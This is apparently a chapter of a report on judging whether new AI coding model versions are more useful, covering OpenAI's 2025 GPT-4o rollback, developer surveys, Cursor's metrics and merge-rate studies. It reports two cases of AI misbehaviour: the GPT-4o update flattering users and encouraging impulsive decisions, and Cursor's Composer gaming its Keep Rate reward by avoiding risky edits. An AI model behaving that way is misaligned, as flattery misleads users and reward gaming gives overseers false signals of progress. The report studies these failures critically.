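A company can release a worse model despite good test scores and user ratings. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

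Before launch, OpenAI ran offline tests of the update in areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the new version. The only warning came from some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model and thought this one "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's launch checks tested for it. Managers decided to launch the update based on the test results and user data, despite the testers' unease.

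Within three days of starting the rollout, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

User ratings had also helped cause the problem. The update's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, so the model learned partly from the kind of rating OpenAI would later use to evaluate it. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Once a company trains a model to earn thumbs-up ratings, a rise in those ratings is poor evidence that the model has become more useful.

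The timing of the ratings made this worse. A person who asks whether to quit a job can rate the answer's warmth immediately but may need months to find out whether the advice was good. In its first statement about the update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". By August, it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

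The episode resembles the imagined team that liked a new version for its confident manner and then had to spend time fixing its mistakes. It shows that ratings can look good while a model becomes less useful, but not how often this happens. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell whether users strongly preferred the update or barely noticed it. The expert testers' doubts were justified here, but OpenAI did not report how often they have had doubts about a model that turned out to be fine. A company that held back every version someone found slightly off might never release one.

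Coding products have some protection against flattery, because broken code eventually fails visibly. But the OpenHands rating prompt appears as soon as the agent stops, often before anyone has used the code. A company could ask a random sample of users to rate the same work again a week later. If a new version led in the immediate ratings but not in the later ones, its manner would be a likely reason for the early lead. As a different safeguard, OpenAI said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when the A/B test looked good.

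## Developer surveys and the wording of their questions

In a survey, researchers can ask about a whole month of work and include people who gave up on the tool, whereas a rating prompt inside a product reaches only current users, usually moments after the agent stops. Several organizations survey thousands of developers every year, and people often cite the results when arguing about whether AI is becoming more useful. But most of the questions are about "AI tools" in general, so the answers cannot be used to compare one model version with another.

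### What the questions cover

Developer surveys usually cover use, trust, satisfaction, time saved and the value of the work, and the same people can answer very differently on each subject. The programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow runs one of the largest. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 70% of people who used AI agents agreed that agents had cut the time they spent on particular tasks. Only 37.5% agreed that agents had improved their code quality, and 17% agreed that agents had improved collaboration in their team.

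Summaries of a survey can also fail to match its questions. Stack Overflow reported that 52% of developers saw a positive effect on their productivity, but developers had been asked whether AI had changed how they completed their work. A developer who now spends mornings correcting an agent's mistakes could truthfully answer yes. Stack Overflow also wrote that the share of professional developers who thought AI struggled with complex tasks had dropped from 35% to 29%. In the 2025 data, 29% thought AI handled such tasks well, while 41% rated it bad or very poor. If the 35% also counts those who thought AI handled them well, opinion got worse.

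The phrase "AI tools" also makes versions harder to compare. The software company JetBrains collected answers for its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) between April and June 2025. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update during those months, so two ChatGPT users who answered a few weeks apart could have been judging different versions. Other respondents had in mind another company's model, an autocomplete feature or several products at once.

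Stack Overflow's 2026 survey came somewhat closer to distinguishing model versions by asking about model providers. According to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models about equally, and slightly more of them wanted to keep using Anthropic's. These answers still don't separate one version from the next, because each company released several during the year.

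### Stack Overflow's trend from 2023 to 2026

In Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), the share of developers using AI rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024, and the answers for 2025 add up to about 79%. But favorable views of AI fell from more than 70% in 2023 and 2024 to 60% in 2025. Rowe's *Survey* (2025) reports that trust in the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% to 33% in a year, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that distrust rose from 31% to 46%. Coding benchmark scores rose steeply over the same period.

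The most common frustration in 2025, which 66% of respondents selected, was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". This sounds like the faults that METR's maintainers found in patches that had passed the tests. But Stack Overflow asked which problems people had encountered, not how often. A developer who got one almost-right solution all year counts the same as one who gets ten a day, so a new version could make such solutions much rarer without changing the 66%.

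The fall in favorable views may also reflect who answered. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question about use also gave an opinion, including the 16% who did not use AI and had no plans to. If none of those people viewed it favorably, the share among everyone else was 71%, about the same as the year before. The fall could therefore be mostly due to a change in who was asked, if Stack Overflow had put the earlier question only to users and likely users. The fall in trust is harder to explain this way, because the same calculation raises the 2025 figure only to 39%, still below the earlier 43%.

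Favorable views rose slightly in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), from 60% to 62%, but remained well below their 2023 and 2024 levels. If both surveys had drawn random samples, the 95% interval for the rise would be about 1.4 to 3.3 points. But respondents chose whether to take part, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. Total responses fell from about 49,000 to 30,903, and the share of respondents who reached and answered this question fell from 68% to 47%.

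Stack Overflow also reworded two answer options, changing "favorable" to "somewhat favorable" and "indifferent" to "neutral". The share choosing "very favorable" rose from 23% to 32%, but some of those people may have held the same opinion in 2025 and found "somewhat favorable" too weak to describe it. Unfavorable answers also rose, from 20.4% to 21.5%.

Trust is even harder to compare. Stack Overflow announced that 87% now had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier (its 2025 report had said 33%). In 2025 people had placed themselves on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 they chose among these statements:

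| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose a statement beginning with "trust". A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 and checked all of its work could pick the top statement in 2026 without changing their mind. Counting only the people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, which would suggest that trust fell, but the data support neither a rise nor a fall.

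Stack Overflow also changed its question about use. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), until 2025 the survey asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about tools or agents in their role at work and had them tick each kind they used, which may have reminded some people to count a chatbot they would otherwise have forgotten. Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data instead counted people who create code as a primary part of their job.

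### DORA, JetBrains and Atlassian

In 2025, DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, found that 90% of respondents used AI at work and more than 80% felt more productive, as summarized in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026). Stack Overflow's lower figure of 52% came from a question about changes in how people work, and its respondents included students and people who didn't use AI. These differences could account for much of the gap, even if developers in both surveys had identical experiences.

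DORA also found that teams using more AI delivered more changes but had more trouble with unstable releases. In *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), DORA's Nathen Harvey says AI amplifies an organization's existing strengths and weaknesses, and he points to code review as a bottleneck. A better model might therefore help a team that reviews code quickly but do little for one with a two-week review backlog, and averaging the two teams' answers would hide that difference.

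JetBrains' 2025 survey covered 24,534 developers. The company weighted the answers by geography, employment, programming language and use of its own products to match each group's estimated share of developers. It warns that its customers may still have been more likely to respond. The 2026 edition, published in November, covered 28,945 developers. An automatically generated news item, DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), reports that 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work and that 58% said AI-generated code needed extra review.

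The two 2026 surveys report different usage figures for the same tools. Stack Overflow put Claude Code at 66% and GitHub Copilot at 59%, while JetBrains put them at 39% and 21%. Stack Overflow appears to have counted only people who use coding agents, about two-thirds of its AI users. As shares of all AI users, its figures would be roughly 44% and 39%. Claude Code's share would then be close to JetBrains' figure, but Copilot's would still be far higher, perhaps because one survey counted any use and the other regular use, or because the two companies reach different developers.

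A survey by Atlassian, which makes project management software, showed a much larger swing. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI. The models did not get that much worse in a year, so the drop may reflect a change in the sample, the question, or what developers compared themselves with. A developer who saved ten hours compared with working by hand might save only one compared with using last year's AI, and "time saved" could mean either.

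### Speed and value

METR tried to ask more precise questions in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked separately how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR worded the question about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

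The two can differ when AI leads people to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and AI doesn't speed up their main work at all. The researcher spends four hours with an AI model building a website for a project. The site would have taken 120 hours by hand, so nobody would have built it. It is worth about as much as six hours of the main work. Later, a new model version makes interactive dashboards just as quick to build. The researcher starts building one of those every week too, although it is worth only two hours of the main work.

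| | Main work | Website and dashboard | Time for the same tasks by hand | Speed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 hours | none | 40 hours | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Old version | 36 hours | 4 hours | 36 + 120 = 156 hours | 156 / 40 = 3.9 | (36 + 6) / 40 = 1.05 |
| New version | 32 hours | 8 hours | 32 + 240 = 272 hours | 272 / 40 = 6.8 | (32 + 6 + 2) / 40 = 1.00 |

The upgrade raises the speed figure by almost three-quarters, so a survey about speed would show a large improvement, even though the value of the week's work returns to its starting level. The speed figure also depends on which tasks people have in mind, because the speedup is zero under both versions for the work this researcher would have done anyway. METR suspects that staff who answered Anthropic's internal surveys were thinking of the tasks they did with AI, which would inflate their estimates.

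METR expected many cases like this and was surprised that the reported gap between speed and value was not larger. Value is harder to judge than time, since a researcher may not know for years whether a week's work mattered.

Respondents also estimated how much AI had raised the value of their work a year earlier and how much it would a year later. The medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The first figure relies on memory, and someone convinced that AI has improved may remember it as having been less useful than it seemed at the time. As a rough check, developers in METR's 2025 trial estimated a similar gain while they were using the tools. Both the models and the coding software changed many times between March 2025 and March 2026, so the rise cannot show which changes helped.

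### How far to believe the answers

METR checked whether each person's answers were consistent. Someone who says they would have needed two months to match last month's work without AI should also say they would have produced half as much value last month without AI. Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, but the answers to these two questions, which METR had designed to match, differed noticeably.

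METR also gave each response points for contradictions, such as reporting more experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind. It removed the 10 of 359 responses that scored above five. Only about a third of the responses had no flags, but changing the cutoff made little difference to most of the main results. It affected the median for speed more.

One of these checks would be a mistake in a survey about new versions. METR gave points to people whose estimates of AI's value declined over time, up to two points for each pair of dates. Someone who put AI's value at 4x for 2025, 2x for 2026 and no gain for 2027 would get six points and be excluded from the data, even though those answers are consistent and a disappointed user might believe them.

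Consistent answers can still be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey, and METR weakly favors the explanation that knowing about this result made them more realistic. Other possible explanations are that it made them too cautious or that their work offers fewer chances to benefit from AI. If hearing about a study can change the answers, many angry posts about a new model could change them too.

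METR examined the seven people who gave answers of 10 times or higher on at least two value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both were exaggerating. It doubted two more because their descriptions did not fit what it knew of AI agents. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. The other two had said too little to judge. These extreme answers barely affect a median, but they would raise an average considerably.

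The sample is a weakness, and consistency checks cannot correct for it. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey, even though METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. The medians for these 349 people may be far from those for technical workers in general.

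### Designing a survey for a version change

A survey meant to detect a difference between versions should use a fixed panel, questioning the same people before and after a release. People differ a lot in how generously they rate, and comparing each person with themselves removes most of that variation. As noted earlier, detecting a change of 0.2 stars takes about 565 ratings per version from separate groups of users. If the same person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.6, about 226 people answering twice would be enough.

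A panel alone still can't separate the new version from everything else that changed that month. The remedy is to give the new version to a random half of the panel and keep the rest on the old one for a few weeks. The invented ratings below show why this matters:

| | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the new version | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
| Stayed on the old version | 3.8 | 3.5 | −0.3 |

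Satisfaction fell slightly among people who upgraded, but it fell further among those who stayed on the old version, perhaps because their expectations rose, as those of arena voters did. The new version is therefore about 0.2 stars better, though anyone who surveyed only the people who upgraded would conclude that it was slightly worse. Adding the comparison group raises the number of people needed to about 900, half in each group.

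The software should record which version each person used, since many users don't know. Where possible, it should hide the version's name by showing both halves of the participants the same neutral label. At the end, the researchers can ask participants which version they think they used. If most guess correctly, the version's reputation may have influenced their ratings.

Questions about specific recent tasks leave less room for guesswork than "How much more productive does AI make you?" The researchers could pick one of last week's tasks at random from the product's records, then ask whether the person kept the result, how many minutes they spent correcting it, and what they would have done without AI. The choice should be random because people who pick their own task tend to remember one that went very well or very badly. The wording and answer options need to be exactly the same in every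 round, as Stack Overflow's trust question shows.

Ratings also depend on when the survey is run. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing shape, weight and edge, so the cook has to relearn it every time. Ratings from the first week after an upgrade partly measure this relearning. A second round six weeks later would show whether the complaints last. The researchers should also keep surveying people who cancel their subscriptions, because a panel that loses its unhappiest members will seem to grow more satisfied.

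Anthropic has polled its own staff about named models. METR notes that the surveys in the Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reports had fewer than 20 participants each, while a poll about the company's Mythos model had 130. Even with 20 people in each of two separate polls, the 95% interval for a difference in star ratings would be about ±0.74 stars. The respondents also knew which model they were rating and worked for the company that made it.

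METR wants to survey the same participants again over time. It could then compare their forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027 with what they report that month. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of people's work more accurately than the people themselves. To compare model versions, METR would also need to record which model each participant was using and survey them shortly before and after a release.

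## What usage records and a model's withdrawal show

A survey depends on people remembering which model they used and how the work went. Coding tools and code-hosting sites record much of this automatically for every user, not only those who answer surveys. These records show what people did with a model's output but rarely why, and most of what they measure can change for reasons unrelated to the model.

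### What each record stands for

| Record | What it stands for | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of an edit | The developer thought the edit was good enough to try | Developers checking less carefully |
| Share of the agent's code still there after a set time | The code survived later work | The agent attempting only easy edits |
| Push | Someone uploaded changes to a shared project | Habits of splitting work into small or large pieces |
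| Merge | Someone with permission let the change into the project | Who that person is, and how strict |
| Revert | A merged change did enough harm for someone to undo it | Teams repairing faults instead of undoing them |
| Model choice | The developer expected this model to suit the task | Price, usage limits, default settings, company rules |

Acceptance is the easiest of these to misread. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it depends on how well an edit matches what the user wanted and on the user's threshold for applying generated code. Experienced developers accept more of the agent's edits, so a version that attracts them will look better. The threshold can also change. *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% within one month, around the time Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out. These developers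 may have had good reason to trust the new models, but acceptance would have risen even if the code had been no better.

Reverts are better evidence of harm, but they are very rare. In a sample of Claude Code users that Hua followed, 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests (0.3%) were reverted within 30 days. A study would need roughly 15,600 merged pull requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had halved this rate.

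### Cursor's benchmark and its online measures

Cursor tests models against each other on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and with live users. Its evaluation team built CursorBench after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview with Cursor engineer Nate Schmidt.

The tasks come from real sessions by Cursor's engineers. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that a tool traces committed code back to the request that produced it, which supplies a task and a known solution. The requests are short and often vague. One is a pasted error trace and the word "fix". Another gives the wrong part of the program as the cause of a problem, to test whether the model challenges the mistake.

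Cursor runs A/B tests on live users. Heule and Katz describe two main measures in *Continually improving our agent harness*. "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after fixed intervals. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether the user is satisfied. A user who moves on to another feature counts as satisfied, and one who pastes an error trace does not.

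Jain reports that CursorBench's ranking of models agrees more closely with the online measures than public benchmarks' rankings do. That is plausible, since CursorBench's tasks resemble the users' work. But Jain gives no figures for the online measures, so outsiders can't tell how close the agreement is. The claim is also about how different models rank, not how much one version improves on the last.

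*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives online figures for one update to Cursor's own model, Composer 1.5. The agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The paper gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. Cursor also trains Composer on users' reactions, which creates the same difficulty as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings.

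At least once, the model increased its reward without improving its work. The reward did not penalize Composer for code it did not write, and Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Suppose an old version writes 1,000 lines, of which users keep 800. A new version avoids the hard half and writes 500 lines, of which users keep 450. Keep Rate rises from 80% to 90%, but users keep little more than half as much code. Reports of Keep Rate should therefore also give the amount of code written.

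### Which models developers choose

If a new version is more useful, more people should choose it when they are free to. In practice, the answer depends on how one counts. Vantage's *Model index* (2026) gives each model's share of spending and number of developers for the first half of August:

| Model | Share of spending | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.6% | 10,570 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | 3,224 |
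| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.4% | 6,809 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.3% | 13,463 |

Among the ten models with the most spending, Fable 5 ranks second by spending but seventh by number of developers. Its average user spent about eleven times as much on it as the average Sonnet 5 user did on Sonnet 5. A high price accounts for some of this difference, and heavy users may account for the rest.

Cheaper models also gained more users. According to Jellyfish, which analyzes the activity of engineering teams, the share of Claude Code users who used Sonnet 5 rose by 16.2 percentage points from June to July. Fable 5's share rose by only 2.2 points, although it was available to customers for just three days in June.

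None of this means that developers found Fable 5 disappointing. Schmidt, who praises it highly, uses it for the hardest problems and lighter models for routine work. Cost is one reason someone might use such a model sparingly. In the latest Cursor results, Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% on CursorBench at its highest effort setting, at $48.11 a task, and 53.4% at its lowest, at $4.26. Many developers would accept the lower score for less than a tenth of the price.

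Tool choices also spread among colleagues. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), Microsoft researchers examined which of the company's engineers took up GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal. Engineers' odds of trying it in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues in their group had recently used it as when none had. Colleagues' use had a much smaller effect on whether engineers kept using the tool. It raised the odds of using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days, the researchers' measure of retention, by 66%.

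Retention is therefore a better sign of usefulness than first use, but company policy can change both regardless of how useful a tool is. Soon after the study ended in April, Microsoft announced that most of its engineers would lose their licenses for Claude Code, the rival tool. Anyone reading the later logs without knowing this could mistake the lost licenses for thousands of people choosing to stop using it.

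### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A government order created a much better test in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government cited national security and ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic complied by disabling the model for all customers (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Access returned 19 days later, on July 1.

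Hua treats this as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's circumstances regardless of what they want. Ordinary comparisons of usage records can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of who picks it and what work they give it. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, for example, pull requests naming Opus 4.8 merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those naming Fable 5, a statistically significant lead even though Opus 4.8 is the weaker model. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the lead shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant.

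The withdrawal study follows 297 developers who named Fable 5 in a public pull request during its first three days. Over those three days, 82% of their sampled pull requests named it. During the suspension, fewer than 1% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The main outcome is the merge rate, the share of pull requests that merge within seven days.

### Difference-in-differences

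To account for other changes in the same weeks, Hua adds a comparison group of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. For example, if the merge rate were 3 percentage points higher among Fable 5 users when they had access to the model, and 1 point higher among the other developers in the same periods, the estimated effect of access would be 2 points.

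Hua does the same calculation with a regression, which uses every pull request and allows for differences between developers and between days:

Y = α + γ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + ε

- **Y** is 1 if a pull request merged within seven days and 0 if it did not.
- **α** is a separate constant for each developer. It stops the regression from confusing a model's effect with the habits of a developer who merges nearly everything.
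- **γ** is a separate constant for each calendar day. It absorbs whatever affected all developers that day, such as a holiday.
- **P0, P1 and P3** are 1 for pull requests that Fable 5 users opened before the release, during the first three days, and after access returned. Otherwise they are 0. The suspension has no term because it is the baseline.
- **β₁ and β₃** are the differences in merge rate between the suspension and the two periods with Fable 5, after allowing for everything above. Their average is the effect of access.
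- **ε** is the remaining variation.

The result assumes that, without the suspension, the merge rates of the two groups would have moved in parallel. The coefficient β₀ is a partial check on this assumption. Fable 5 was unavailable both before its release and during the suspension, so β₀ should be close to zero.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The check gave −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. Chance could explain the check's result, but it is nearly twice as large as the estimated effect, so the two groups may have diverged for other reasons by more than that effect.

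### Five ordinary upgrades

Hua also examined upgrades in which developers chose to switch. For each one, Hua compared the same developers' merge rates with the old version in the week before the release and with the new version in the week after. The five upgrades in the main analysis cover 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests.

| Upgrade | SWE-Bench Pro score | Change in merge rate (points) |
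|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 53.4% to 64.3% | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 64.3% to 69.2% | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to 5 | 69.2% to 79.2% | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | 79.2% to 89.9% | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 63.2% to 81.3% | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| All five pooled | | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

Pooling gives more weight to more precise estimates. Judging from the intervals, the upgrades to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 account for about 85% of the weight, so the pooled figure mostly describes those two. The drop after Opus 4.7 contributes little to the pooled figure and may be partly due to faults in Claude Code that week.

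Merge rates also fell by 0.7 points over the same weeks among developers who stayed on another model, so the slight overall fall is not good evidence that the new versions were worse. When Hua pooled all eight upgrades of the year, the estimate was −0.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +0.6. The weekly number of merged pull requests rose by 2.4% among developers who switched, relative to developers who did not. That rise was not statistically significant, but its interval, from −4.9% to +10.2%, includes gains that many companies would pay for.

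### How large a gain the merge rate could show

In the week before the five upgrades, 95% of the pull requests by developers who later switched merged within seven days. Even a perfect new model could therefore have raised that rate by only 5 percentage points.

Hua declines to compare benchmark points with merge-rate points directly because they have different baselines. Comparing proportional reductions in failures avoids this problem. Opus 4.8 fails 30.8% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks and Fable 5 fails 20.0%, about 35% fewer. During the suspension, 8.2% of the affected developers' pull requests did not merge within seven days. If Fable 5 also cut that share by 35%, the merge rate for work done with it would rise by 2.9 points.

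The expected effect of access is smaller still, because developers did not use Fable 5 for everything. After it returned, only 27% of their pull requests named it. The share is low partly because one developer's custom footer omits the model's name. Without the pull requests that have this footer, it would be about 37%. Sonnet 5 had also just come out, and until July 7 subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Averaged over the two periods with access, the share naming Fable 5 was 54 percentage points higher than during the suspension. The expected effect is then 2.9 × 0.54, or about 1.6 points.

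Hua measured 1.4 points. The suspension result is therefore almost exactly what we would expect if the benchmark gain had carried over in full, but it is equally compatible with no gain. Hua makes the same adjustment for dilution in reverse, dividing 1.4 by 0.54 to get about 2.7 points per pull request that used Fable 5 (interval −2.6 to +8.0). At the upper end, Fable 5 would have prevented nearly every failure among those pull requests.

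The upgrades are stronger evidence for Hua's conclusion. They cut benchmark failures by roughly a third on average. If unmerged pull requests fell by the same proportion, the merge rate would rise by about 1.5 points, but the pooled interval extends only to +0.2. However, a pull request may go unmerged for reasons no model can prevent, such as a change of plans or someone else fixing the problem first. If only half of the unmerged pull requests were due to the model, the expected rise would be about 0.7 points. That is within the interval of −3.1 to +0.9 that Hua gets after subtracting the change among developers who did not switch.

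Hua replies to the ceiling objection that outcomes with more room to improve did not improve either. Only about three-quarters of pull requests merged within an hour, and that share did not change after the upgrades. The best evidence comes from the automated checks that GitHub runs on new code. Among pull requests that ran any checks, 19% had at least one failure. Cutting that rate by a third would lower it by about 6 percentage points, but the data rule out a fall of more than 1.4 points. The checks are a narrow test, since agents often run a project's tests before opening a pull request, and the failures that remain may have other causes. Even so, a ceiling does not easily explain this result.

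### Who approved the work

Hua looked up who had merged 2,019 of the pull requests in the suspension study. Their own authors had merged 95% of them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour.

A merge in this sample therefore means that a developer considered the job done, which is a weaker standard than METR's maintainers applied. If a new version's code is tidier or easier to maintain, a reviewer who has to maintain it might notice, while an author in a hurry would merge the code from either version. Hua accepts that the estimates are too small if differences between models appear mainly in other people's reviews, but considers a merge the best public signal that a developer thought the code worth keeping.

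A sample with stricter review would leave more room for improvement. In June 2026, 59% to 67% of the pull requests from Cursor's cloud agents merged, depending on the length of the conversation. Repeating the upgrade analysis on records like these would be a much harder test for the older model.

The sample also covers only a small part of Claude Code's use. The tool can write the model's name into each commit (a saved set of changes), but the name appears in the pull request's description only if the developer includes it there. Of 1,219 merged pull requests whose commits named a Claude model, only 1.0% had the name in the description. Hua found that pull requests with the model's name in the description were merged about as often as those with only Claude Code's standard credit line, so they do not seem unusual in that respect.

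A greater concern is that developers may have changed how often they credited the model when they switched models. The share of the affected developers' pull requests that credited Claude fell from 16.5% in Fable 5's first three days to 6.7% during the suspension. The evidence for the suspension period comes from only 84 developers. If they moved their harder jobs to another company's agent for those weeks, Opus 4.8 would look better than it was. Hua reran the analysis on all the pull requests these developers opened, whether or not they named a model, and found an effect of +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). This only partly addresses the concern, because pull requests naming Fable 5 made up 14% of that larger sample in the first three days and 2% after access returned, so any real effect would have been heavily diluted.

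The suspension may have changed more than the benchmark score of the model people used, since Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 could also differ in speed and usage limits. Hua replies that buyers choose a model by its score and get everything else that comes with it, so they need to know the combined effect. That is right for buyers, but for a researcher asking whether benchmarks measure coding ability, the weaker model's greater speed could hide a real difference in ability.

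### Tasks within the older model's reach

Hua's preferred explanation is that the older model could already do most of what people asked of it, so they gained little from a model that could solve harder problems. In an Anthropic survey of 132 engineers and researchers that Hua cites, people mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check and where mistakes mattered little. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. The usage records are consistent with this explanation. Compared with developers who did not switch models, those who did showed little change in the length of their descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or how often they proposed new features.

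These developers had only a week with each new version, which may be too short to change what they attempt. Cursor and Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that developers at first used the better models for more of the same work and took on more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple requests grew by 22% and complex ones by 68%.

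Other things changed over those eight months, and Cursor profits when people use more AI, so the growth can't be credited entirely to better models. But if the lag is typical, Hua measured new versions on work that developers had chosen with the old ones in mind. The full benefit might come later and still not show up in the merge rate, because developers who start handing over jobs that older models couldn't do may see a larger share of their jobs fail.

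### Code review as the bottleneck

DORA's Nathen Harvey named code review as a bottleneck, and companies' records support this. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms using Jellyfish records from January 2021 to March 2026. It also used difference-in-differences, comparing firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted later or not at all.

After firms adopted coding agents, engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the issues that teams closed in their project-tracking software, which happens once the code is running in the product. The number of closed issues rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The issues did not get larger either, judging by a model's predictions of how long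 each would take.

The extra code seems to have piled up in review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar loss between code and releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for such cases, with equal weight on both,

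output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI input raises output to 1.21, and no amount of AI can raise it above 1.26 unless people also do more. The equal weights are illustrative, but each further improvement in the model adds less with any weights.

Both studies compare having AI tools with not having them, or one generation of tools with another, and neither isolates the effect of a model version. But in a team where code review delays work, a version that wrote as much code as the previous one and made it quicker to review would probably be a more useful upgrade than one that wrote more code.

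### Two tools at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a clearer gain at an earlier stage of the work. They predicted how many pull requests adopters of Copilot CLI or Claude Code would have merged without the tools, based on engineers who had adopted neither. From January 5 to April 29, 2026, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The researchers caution that merged pull requests are not the same as value, and that counting them rewards small, frequent changes.

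Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February and Opus 4.7 in mid-April, but the estimated gain fell from 29.4% in February to 20.0% in March and April. The intervals overlap widely, and the study did not track which model each engineer used, so this is at most weak evidence that newer versions made little difference to the count.

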